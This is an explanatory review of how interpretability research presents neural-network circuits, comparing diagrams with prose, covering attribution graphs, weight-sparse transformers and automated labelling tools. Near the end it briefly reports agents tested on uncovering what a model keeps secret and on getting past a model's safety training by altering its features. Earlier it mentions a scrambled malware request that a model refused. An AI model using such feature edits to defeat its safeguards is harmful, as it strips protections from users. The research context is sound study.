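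The diagram isn't always the better choice for experts, either. In a 1992 study by Lambiotte and Dansereau, students listened to a biology lecture while looking at a knowledge map (a diagram of linked ideas), a topic outline or a list of key terms. Students who knew little biology remembered more of the central ideas with the map than with the list (*d* = 0.61), while those who knew more did better with the list (−0.85). The outline also helped novices slightly compared with the list (0.29), and the others again did better with the list (−1.05). An outline is text, so the structure probably mattered more than the drawing. Students who already had a structure in mind did best with the list, which had the least structure of its own.

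The kind of diagram matters too. Potelle and Rouet (2003) gave people a hypertext on social psychology with a hierarchical map, a network map or an alphabetical list of topics. People with little knowledge recalled more with the hierarchical map than with the network (0.84), and more even with the alphabetical list than with the network (0.60). More knowledgeable people did better with the network, but those differences were not significant, with about 15 people per comparison. Attribution graphs are networks, so a newcomer may be better off starting with a simple hierarchy of supernodes.

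Experts can also need help if the material is hard enough. Lee and colleagues (2006) taught middle-school pupils about gases using a simulation that showed temperature, pressure and volume as words and numbers, with or without pictures such as a burner for temperature. When the lesson covered two of these quantities at a time, the pictures helped pupils with little science knowledge (1.60) and hindered those with more (−1.39). When it covered all three at once, the pictures helped both groups. A specialist reading an unfamiliar graph with hundreds of nodes may be in a similar position to a novice.

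### Matching the form to the question

Experts and novices alike may find a text good for one question and awkward for another. Here are two ways to write the same rules about travelling to work:

> If it is raining: if you have an umbrella, walk; otherwise, take the bus. If it is not raining, cycle.

> Walk if it is raining and you have an umbrella. Take the bus if it is raining and you have no umbrella. Cycle if it is not raining.

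Suppose it is raining and you have no umbrella. To find out what to do, you can follow the upper version from left to right until you reach "take the bus". In the lower version, you may have to check each action in turn. But if you want to know when you take the bus, the lower version has the answer in one sentence, while in the upper one you have to find "take the bus" and work backwards through the conditions.

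The psychologists David Gilmore and Thomas Green proposed the *match-mismatch* hypothesis, which holds that people solve problems more easily when the structure of a notation matches the structure of the question. It grew out of experiments with text alone. In *Conditional program statements and their comprehensibility to professional programmers*, Green tested how well programmers could trace what a program would do, and how well they could work out which conditions would lead it to a given point. According to the summary in *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs*, forwards notations, like the upper version above, made sequences easier to follow, and backwards notations made conditions easier to find.

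Green, Marian Petre and Rachel Bellamy extended the test to diagrams in 1991. They used LabVIEW, a programming language in which programs look like circuit diagrams. LabVIEW has both a forwards and a backwards way of drawing conditional rules, which they compared with forwards and backwards text. Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues report in *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams* that matching the notation to the question helped, but less than expected. The difference between diagrams and text was larger, with people taking twice as long to answer from the diagrams as from the text.

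Moher and colleagues repeated the design in 1993 with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between circles. They again found the match-mismatch effect in text, but not in the diagrams. With the Petri nets, people answered backwards questions faster than forwards ones, even though one of the three nets was meant to suit forwards questions. People did worse with two of the nets than with the equivalent text, and about as well with the third. *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture* (Chattratichart and Kuljis, 2001) later found some support for the hypothesis when first-year students read graphical programs. The evidence for the match-mismatch hypothesis is therefore good in text but mixed in diagrams.

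Other diagrams do better than LabVIEW on conditional questions. Blackwell and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which David Scanlan asked programming students which conditions would trigger a given action. Students who saw the rules as a flowchart answered faster and more accurately than those who saw structured text, for both simple and complex rules. A flowchart has a separate branch for each outcome, which a reader can trace back to find the conditions.

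Bill Curtis and colleagues, also in 1989, tested a wider range of formats on professional programmers. They combined three ways of expressing the content (ordinary prose, a restricted language and symbols) with three layouts (sequential, branching and hierarchical). The programmers had to understand, write, debug or modify programs. Prose was the worst of the three for most tasks, while the restricted language and the symbols did about equally well. A branching layout helped in some tasks where the order of execution mattered, but the restricted language in a sequential layout usually did at least as well as any other combination.

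This result suggests an alternative to both paragraphs and graphs for explaining a circuit. A line such as "'say Austin' ← 'Texas', 'capital'" is text, but it takes no more effort to scan than an arrow. The writer still has to sort such lines by either cause or effect, whereas readers can follow a graph's arrows in both directions, as long as there aren't too many. Blackwell (1998), in *Metaphor in Diagrams*, repeats Green's warning that people have only a few "mental fingers" for keeping their place while they trace several paths.

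### Reading diagrams is a skill

Perhaps people were slow with LabVIEW's diagrams because they had not learned to read them well. Green and Petre argue that much of a diagram's readability comes from *secondary notation*, the use of layout and grouping to show structure that the formal symbols don't express. For example, an engineer might draw the components of an amplifier close together, though the circuit would be the same if they were scattered over the page.

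Green and Petre watched expert electronics designers and novice LabVIEW programmers at work. The designers noticed and used such groups, and tended to choose similar strategies to suit the problem. The programmers seemed unaware of the groups, and some changed strategy halfway through a task. In *Why looking isn't always seeing* (1995), Petre concludes that a notation's support for the conventions experts expect matters more than whether it is visual or textual.

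The two groups differed in more than their skill with diagrams, so we can't tell from these observations how much training would help. But the observations fit Larkin and Simon's point that a diagram helps only people who know how to use it, and Mason's finding that people misread plain lines as running both ways. Even basic pictorial conventions take learning. *Correction: A Picture is Worth 84.1 Words* describes Alan Bishop's experience of teaching children in a non-Western culture, who had trouble with perspective, reading comic-strip panels from left to right, and seeing movement in a still picture.

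Designers often try to make up for users' lack of skill with a visual metaphor, such as the folders and wastebasket on a computer screen. Blackwell tested how much this helps in two experiments, comparing experienced programmers with people who had never programmed as they learned a visual programming language or other diagrams with varying amounts of metaphor. The metaphors had little effect compared with experience. In later experiments, they helped little with problem solving and mainly helped people remember what the diagrams meant, especially when people made up their own metaphors.

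Blackwell's comparison is about metaphor, so it doesn't show that experience matters more than the choice between a diagram and prose. The experienced group also had general computing skill, which is broader than skill at reading one notation. Still, someone publishing circuit graphs would probably help newcomers more by giving them a few practice graphs than by drawing features as factories or switches.

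Readers also differ in *spatial ability*, such as how well they can imagine an object rotating. Mayer expected pictures to help readers with high spatial ability more. This ability is hard to separate from knowledge. In a 2005 study of time zones and the Earth's rotation, Schnotz and Rasch found that students with lower combined scores for prior knowledge and intelligence answered some questions better after still pictures than after animations, while students with higher scores did equally well with both. Either knowledge or intelligence could explain the difference. Spatial ability may matter less for a four-node causal graph, because readers don't have to imagine it rotating or moving.

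### Which combinations have researchers tested?

The table has a column for each of two kinds of reader and a row for each of three kinds of question. A cell in the expert column is filled only if researchers compared a diagram with words and either measured their readers' knowledge or trained them. This rule excludes Curtis's study of professional programmers, which also mixed several kinds of question in its tasks. Green, Petre and Bellamy did not train their readers either, so their result can't show whether people would catch up on LabVIEW's diagrams with practice.

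The path-tracing result for novices comes from Corter's and Mason's experiments, which mostly used letters as variables. Mason's graph did not help when the variables were familiar, and causal information can worsen decisions about familiar topics, so experts may not gain as much as novices.

| Question | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Overview: what are the main ideas? | Knowledge map better than a list of terms | List of terms better than a knowledge map |
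| Path tracing: how does A affect B? | Graph better than sentences | **No experiment** |
| Conditional: when does B happen? | Flowchart better than structured text | **No experiment** |

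## How do published circuit explanations combine graphs and prose?

Researchers who publish neural-network circuits write largely for other experts, and the experiments are least informative about how to explain things to those readers. The best-known papers contain both a graph and a commentary, but the contents of both have changed considerably since 2020.

### From pictures to labels

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. To show what a feature detects, they adjusted an image until the feature responded strongly. They joined these pictures with the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another.

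One published circuit detects curves. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one form a five-by-five grid because the later neuron takes input from 25 positions in the image. The positive weights lie along a curve, which would be hard to see in a list of the same 25 numbers. From the grid, a reader can see that the later neuron responds to a small piece of curve at each point along a larger one.

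Another circuit recognises dogs' heads. One path handles heads facing left and another handles heads facing right. The two paths inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The text also describes more direct paths that bypass both, like the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the curve-detection algorithm as an artificial network. A working copy tests an explanation more strictly than a figure or a paragraph does, because anyone can check whether the copy detects curves.

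A feature for "Texas" has no such picture, so figures of language models depend on labels. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small handles the prompt that Chen and colleagues later used, about Mary and John going to the store and John giving someone a drink. They traced the correct answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that copy information from one position in a text to another. Their figure sorts the heads into seven classes and uses arrows to show which positions each class reads from and writes to. The text beside it gives a three-step algorithm: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

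The algorithm is much simpler than the figure. Three of the seven classes of heads correspond to its steps. Two more find the repeated name by another method, one works against the correct answer, and one consists of backups. Someone who knew only the algorithm would expect the model to fail if researchers disabled the heads that output the name, but the backup heads then output it instead.

Wang and colleagues also use the text to say what they did not study. They examined only attention heads, although the model cannot do the task if they disable all its MLP layers after the first. They say the circuit fails their hardest tests, and they guess that the heads that oppose the right answer might help the model hedge.

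### From millions of arrows to a few boxes

The attribution graphs that Anthropic published in 2025 go through many more steps before a reader sees them. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

Researchers first replace part of the model with more readable features. Where these features fail to reproduce the original computation, an *error node* supplies the difference. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a reader can't trace a path back past one. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused.

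The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so the graph shows what information moved between words but not why. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model answered "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that earlier word because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this problem made their graphs "essentially useless". The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when the model gave its answer because one feature had suppressed another.

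The raw graph can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. The number on each arrow is

*A* = *a* × *w*,

where *a* is how active the source feature is and *w* is the weight from it to the target. A feature adds up its incoming arrows and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. This settles how causes combine, at least inside the substitute model. Suppose two arrows contribute 2 units each. If the threshold is 3, the feature needs both, and if it is 1, either is enough.

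The researchers then prune the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows that most influence the answer. The table shows the effect for another acronym prompt. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features or words still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or removed nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
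| 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts cost little, since removing 99 nodes lowers completeness by only 0.04. Removing the last 28 lowers it by 0.12.

Researchers explore the pruned graph on an interactive page, where they can click a node to see the passages that activate it. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw data "not particularly useful" without such an interface, which they warn takes time to learn.

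Next, the researchers label the features by hand. Features that respond to one word or promote one word are the easiest to label, and the abstract ones in the middle layers take more work. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features by testing each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 added to a number ending in 9, so it would not respond to 2 + 3. They expect labels to be worse in areas less tidy than arithmetic.

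The researchers then group features into supernodes. In the acronym example, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers combine the features into one box. The grouping depends on what they want to show. A "Michael Jordan" group in another graph includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

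A group's name can also suggest a more general feature than the model has. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would be, but found none. They did not measure how coherent their groups are, and they leave readers to judge this.

The simplified figure has the prompt at the bottom, the answer at the top and the supernodes between them. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for their own initial, and these promote "say DAG". "National" has little influence on the answer, and in the commentary Ameisen and colleagues say they suspect this is because it mainly affects attention, which the graph cannot show. Prose is useful here because a reader could not tell from the drawing whether the word was unimportant or the method had missed its role.

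The figure also leaves out parts the researchers call "boring", such as features that indicate only that a prompt is about mathematics. It drops the numbers on the arrows too, so readers can't work out how the influences combine.

Finally, the researchers test the figure by intervening in the original model. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as the figure implies. Interventions do not always produce the expected result. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally gives the correct answer to 36 + 59, which is 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, it answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

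These tests are also not fully independent of the graphs they check. Lindsey and colleagues hold attention fixed during an intervention and choose the range of layers where the intervention has the largest effect. Some effects on other features match the graph automatically because of how the intervention works, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer. In a broader check, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of disabling the first feature. Predictions were worse for effects many layers later.

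Readers can find nearly all these losses in the two papers, mostly in footnotes and sections on limitations. Lindsey and colleagues say early on that their figures are "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Most people will look at the simplified figure, but only the pruned graph has a completeness score. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour a simplified figure explains, so readers cannot know how much it leaves out.

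### How long a graph takes to read

Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing it can take longer. In a public summary of the work, Anthropic gives a higher estimate of a few hours of human effort per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. These figures are the researchers' impressions of their own work, not results from timed trials.

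Time spent studying an attribution graph doesn't always produce an explanation. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the method succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts tried. Results also varied within a single topic. When the paper examined how the model plans rhymes, it found features for the planned word in about half the poems.

Lindsey and colleagues drew the simplified figures so that people could follow the paper without using the interface. Those readers can't easily check the choices behind a figure, such as which features belong in a group, unless they look at the full graph.

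### Shared tools

It has become easier to go back from a simplified figure to the full graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library for making attribution graphs of openly available models, and an interface for it on the website Neuronpedia. Users can generate a graph for their own prompt, annotate it, share it, and change a feature's value to see how the model's output changes. Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), published that August, announced that the Neuronpedia interface itself now supported interventions and scrolling for long prompts. An author can now publish a simple figure with a link to the full graph, where a sceptical reader can regroup the features or suppress one.

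People had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by that summer, when Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote a review with researchers from several organisations. The review compares an attribution graph to an "execution trace", a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show the model's general method for addition. To find that method, researchers have to compare many graphs.

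Researchers have also begun to add attention to the graphs. In July 2025, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced a version for Neuronpedia, based on work by the group OpenMOSS. This version shows attention as triangles and other features as circles. Selecting a triangle opens a panel that lists the features that cause the model to attend from one word to another, which the "Aunt Sally" graph lacked. The tool launched with one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

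*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces circuits through a model's own neurons rather than substitute features. It reports that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard subject-verb agreement task. Using the neurons directly avoids one source of error, but a figure with 100 nodes would still need grouping or pruning.

### Circuits small enough to draw whole

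A more radical solution is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. To remove a part, they fixed its activity at its average value. The circuits in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient.

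The researchers chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent roughly a researcher-day on each, partly to remove leftover nodes by hand. They tell readers in both the caption and the text how far to trust each explanation.

| Task | How the caption describes the figure | How sure the text is |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string with the right quotation mark | "We omit no detail" | "confident" |
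| Closing a list with the right number of brackets | "simplified illustration" | "reasonably confident" |
| Remembering what type a variable has | "rough schematic" | "we believe" |

This convention is useful and adds only a few words. It puts the warning on the drawing itself, whereas readers of Anthropic's simplified figures have to learn from the surrounding text that the figures are simplified.

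The bracket circuit also shows why a drawing needs words. A reader could predict one of the model's errors from the word "averages", but not from arrows alone. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. If each opening bracket contributes 1 unit, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 tokens give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long nested list would make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Such lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

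The caption lists 7 nodes and 4 connections in this circuit. Readers learn how much the drawing simplifies only from the text, which reports that the explanation leaves out another 59 components with 1,217 connections to the rest of the network.

Lin and colleagues later released a viewer for one of these sparse models and warned that nobody had fully validated it. The viewer shows two sets of examples for each neuron, because positive and negative activity can mean different things. One neuron is strongly positive on the Python keyword "for" and strongly negative on the function "sorted", so a single label would describe only half of what it does.

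The related project Weightpedia tries to explain individual weights. Its researchers set one weight to zero, see which predictions change, and try to write a short rule that predicts when the weight matters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have such explanations, which is not true of ordinary models. Most circuit figures label the nodes but not the arrows. If these explanations hold up, each arrow could have its own caption, although this might crowd even a small circuit's diagram.

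### One figure, claim by claim

The circuit for closing a string is the best candidate for comparing graph and prose closely, because its drawing is supposed to be complete. A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind.

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, and copies a value from wherever the match is strong. In this circuit, two neurons in the first layer process the opening mark. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. The "quote type classifier" is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The model then predicts the matching mark.

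Gao and colleagues' drawing has 12 nodes and 9 edges, with a number on each weight. It also shows how the causes combine, using a symbol for multiplication and merging lines for addition.

The same circuit appears, with a separate caption, in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a web page for a wider audience. The table compares the drawing with all the accompanying prose, including both captions.

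| Claim | Drawing | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| The detector and the classifier feed the head in layer 10 | yes | yes |
| The detector is the key and the classifier is the value | yes | yes |
| The head's output determines the closing mark | yes | yes |
| The size and sign of each weight | yes | no |
| Exactly where signals add and where they multiply | yes | no |
| How active the important nodes are on sample code | yes | only in part |
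| The researchers hand-picked those samples | no | yes |
| The circuit works without the rest of the model, and the model fails without the circuit | no | yes |
| The four main components have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9 | no | yes |
| Some nodes also respond to other things outside this task | no | yes |

The drawing and the prose each contain information the other lacks. The prose omits the weights needed to redraw the figure, but its last four claims concern the evidence and the rest of the model, which the drawing doesn't show. "We omit no detail" is true only of the circuit, because the same components have 32 other connections that this task doesn't use.

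A reader of either the drawing or the prose could predict that if researchers made the classifier negative while the model was completing a string that opened with a double quote, the model would shift towards a single quote. Gao and colleagues did nearly this in an ordinary model, using a similar sparse model to work out what to change, and the probability of a single quote rose steeply. But a reader would need the numbers in the drawing to predict the effect of halving one weight, and the prose to judge whether the explanation applies to other code.

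The two versions are also harder to match than they should be. The paper's main text calls the detector a neuron, while its caption calls it a residual channel, one of the shared slots through which layers pass information. Both descriptions make sense because the neuron writes its result to the channel, but a newcomer could easily mistake them for two different parts. OpenAI's caption lists nine parts (five residual channels, two neurons and two attention channels), while the paper's caption has 12 nodes, probably because the paper counts reading from a channel and writing to it separately.

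Only the first three rows of the table, which together make up the basic mechanism, are repeated in full. A newcomer probably needs that repetition, because the drawing is hard to follow without knowing what a key and a value are.

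## Can a circuit graph be put into words automatically?

Researchers grouped and labelled the features in the Dallas graph by hand. Several teams have now automated this work, usually with language models. Checking the result is harder than producing it, because a fluent description of a circuit can contain errors that are easy to miss.

### How ADAG labels a circuit

In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues automated the whole process, from tracing a circuit to labelling its parts. They tried it on the Dallas prompt and similar questions about state capitals, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

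ADAG starts by tracing the circuit, using the model's own neurons instead of substitute features. A language model predicts the next token by scoring every possible one. ADAG adds up the five highest scores and estimates how much each neuron contributes to the total. The estimate is the neuron's activity multiplied by how much the total changes per unit of that activity. Neurons that contribute more than 0.5 per cent stay in the circuit.

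It then builds an *attribution profile* for each neuron, with two lists of numbers for each prompt. The input list shows how strongly each word of the prompt drives the neuron, and the output list shows how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each likely answer. A "Texas" neuron might have a high number for "Dallas" in its input list and for "Austin" in its output list. Looking only at nearby words would miss much of this information, since Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

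To form supernodes, ADAG compares neurons in pairs. It calculates how similar their input lists are (*a*) and how similar their output lists are (*b*), replaces any negative value with 0, and combines the two:

similarity = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

The result is low if either value is low. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas" (*a* = 0.9) but promote mostly different answers (*b* = 0.1). The ordinary average of *a* and *b* would be 0.5, but this formula gives 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, *b* is negative and the similarity is 0. ADAG averages these values over the prompts and runs a standard clustering algorithm. The researchers set the number of groups, here 64. Almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every answer, compared with 10 per cent of pairs under *k*-means, a simpler and very common method.

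The last step is to describe each group. One language model, the explainer, receives the group's average lists and writes a description. Another, the simulator, receives only the description and the prompts, and predicts the numbers in the lists. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. ADAG generates several descriptions of the inputs and several of the outputs, keeps the best of each, and has Claude Opus 4.6 condense them into a short label, such as "capital city first token".

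Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's for eight groups that researchers had already assembled by hand for the Dallas prompt. The expert had the same information as the explainer, and the simulator scored both sets of descriptions.

| Group | Inputs: human | Inputs: model | Outputs: human | Outputs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
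| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

For inputs, the averages are almost equal (0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the model), though the expert did better on all three "say" groups. For outputs, the expert averaged 0.648 and the model 0.812, with the model doing better on seven groups and tying on the eighth.

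The model's lead on outputs is probably smaller than it looks. Each of its scores is the best of 20 drafts, and the simulator that picked the best draft also graded it. Suppose the 20 drafts averaged 0.65, about the same as the expert's score, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of them would score about 0.84 on average, even though a typical draft was no better than the expert's description. The comparison also involved only one expert and one circuit.

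### What a high score rewards

A correlation depends on the pattern of the numbers, not their size. If a group adds 10 to the score for "Austin", adds 4 for "Dallas" and subtracts 2 for "Houston", a simulator that predicts 5, 2 and −1 gets a perfect correlation despite halving every effect. ADAG also rescales each group's output list so that its largest number in absolute value is 10 or −10 before passing it to the explainer. A group that determines the answer and a group that barely matters can therefore get the same description and the same score.

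ADAG scores each group separately, so the arrows between groups don't affect the scores. All eight descriptions could score well in a summary that left out the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". The score also favours wording that a language model can easily turn into numbers. A list of the cities that a group promotes might score higher than "promotes Texan cities", even if people would find the list harder to remember.

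Interventions are better evidence that the labels describe something real. When Arora and colleagues ran ADAG from start to finish, one of its groups was labelled "Dallas Texas". Switching that group off lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Switching off the "capital city first token" group made the model answer "Texas". Most of the other groups made little difference to the answer when switched off one at a time.

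Automatic descriptions can also be tested against published ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 run its own experiments on the components of six published circuits and describe what each component did. Its descriptions agreed fairly well with the published ones, but those were not always right. For example, researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as attending to the previous token. On 150 new passages, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time.

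Claude could also list from memory the heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John prompt, along with their roles. Its descriptions got much worse when Haklay and colleagues heavily scrambled the experimental results, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. Still, a good match on a famous circuit, such as this one or the Dallas circuit, is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a new one.

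Haklay and colleagues suggest checking groups of attention heads without human labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. On this measure, the human researchers' groups scored better than the agent's average in all five circuits tested, even though the agent's descriptions had seemed competitive.

### From attention heads to sentences

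ADAG labels the parts of a circuit, but a reader usually wants sentences about how the parts produce the answer. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) generated such sentences for 50 prompts of the Mary and John type in GPT-2 small. Mahale swapped the names in each prompt, restored one attention head's normal activity, and measured how far the model's preference for the right name recovered. The six heads with the largest effects accounted for 61.4 per cent of the recovery.

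Mahale then produced explanations by filling in a template with the answer and the heads, and also by having a language model write a sentence or two from the circuit data. For the Mary and John prompt, the template's explanation was that the model predicts "Mary" because two heads, L9H9 and L9H6, attend strongly to that name and copy it. The language model's explanation added that L9H9 gives 66.5 per cent of its attention to Mary and 7.0 per cent to John.

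The language model's explanations scored 99 per cent for quality and the templates scored 60 per cent. But "quality" was a checklist of five items: the heads, the exact attention percentages, the predicted word, and each of the two names. The templates missed two items because they had no blanks for the percentages or for the name John, so adding those blanks would have eliminated the difference. Nobody tested whether either version helped a reader.

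Mahale also measured *faithfulness*, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and split it into two parts. *Sufficiency* is the share of the model's preference for the right name that the cited heads account for. *Comprehensiveness* is the share of that preference that disappears when the researcher disables those heads. The F1 score combines the two with the same formula that ADAG uses for similarity.

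| How the six heads were chosen | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By causal effect | 100% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| By attention pattern | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| At random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Six random heads got almost the same F1 score as the six that Mahale had identified, so F1 is not evidence that an explanation cites the right heads. Disabling Mahale's six left 78 per cent of the preference intact, probably because of the backup heads that Wang and colleagues had found in this circuit.

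The six heads account for only part of the preference, despite their sufficiency score of 100 per cent. The preference averaged 3.36 units on normal prompts and −3.53 on swapped ones, a difference of 6.89. The heads recovered 61.4 per cent of that difference, or about 4.2 units. The sufficiency formula divides by 3.36 rather than 6.89, which probably explains the score.

Both measures depend only on which heads an explanation names. An explanation that named the right heads but wrongly described what they do would score the same as a correct one.

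### Testing names by changing the answer

If a group of features represents Texas, activating it in a prompt about another state should push the model towards "Austin". *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses this idea to test automatically generated names for feature groups in Gemma-2-2B. Birardi and Paulo first released the method, called *probe prompting*, in November 2025.

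A language model writes four or five new prompts about the same concepts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Software then records where each feature is most active in each prompt. Across the new prompts, one feature peaks on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so it is named "say capital". In the Dallas prompt alone, it peaks on "is" and could be mistaken for a feature that detects that word. Other features respond to one particular word, to a family of related words, or weakly to many words. Fixed rules sort the features into these four types and name them, and features with the same type and name form a group. A researcher who doubts a name can trace it to the rule that produced it, which is much harder with a description that a language model has written freely.

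For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups. The resulting graph has a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the hand-made version, but it uses more than 20 times as many features.

To test the names, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for Texas. The model switched to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states, and for 38 when they used the hand-made groups for Texas instead. Random features never worked, and choosing features by their influence on the answer, regardless of name, worked for only 6 states. The table shows the results for all pairs of states and for three other topics.

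| Topic | Switched with named groups | Switched with random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of states | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and several strengths, and counted a success if any of them worked. They tested random features the same way, so the comparison is fair. But a reader who knew only the names could not have predicted the right answer 72.8 per cent of the time, because they would also have needed to know which combination and strength to use. The test also shows that the features can change the answer, but not how they interact in the original circuit.

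Someone who has a specific question may not need a description of the whole circuit. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that answers questions in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents follow the arrows of an attribution graph from feature to feature and can change features to see what happens. The researchers tested them on finding spurious features in the circuits of simple classifiers, discovering what a model has learned to keep secret, and getting past a model's safety training by changing its features.

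On all three tasks, the system did as well as or better than specialised methods that did not use the graph. These tasks are a stricter test than comparing descriptions, because the researchers could check whether the agents had succeeded. Where the system only matched the other methods, the graph may not have helped.

### Describing an activation without a graph

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a single *activation* in words, without using a circuit graph. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one token and one layer. Nobody knows exactly what an activation encodes, so nobody can grade the description directly. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the method instead tests whether a second copy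 of the model can rebuild the activation from the words.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The researchers run the model on some text and record an activation, *h*.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, receives *h* and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A shortened copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and produces an estimate, *ĥ*.
4. The training process measures the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. It adjusts the reconstructor to make this error smaller and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors.

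An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries of the text written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation).

A value of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders typically start at 0.3 to 0.4 and reach 0.6 to 0.8.

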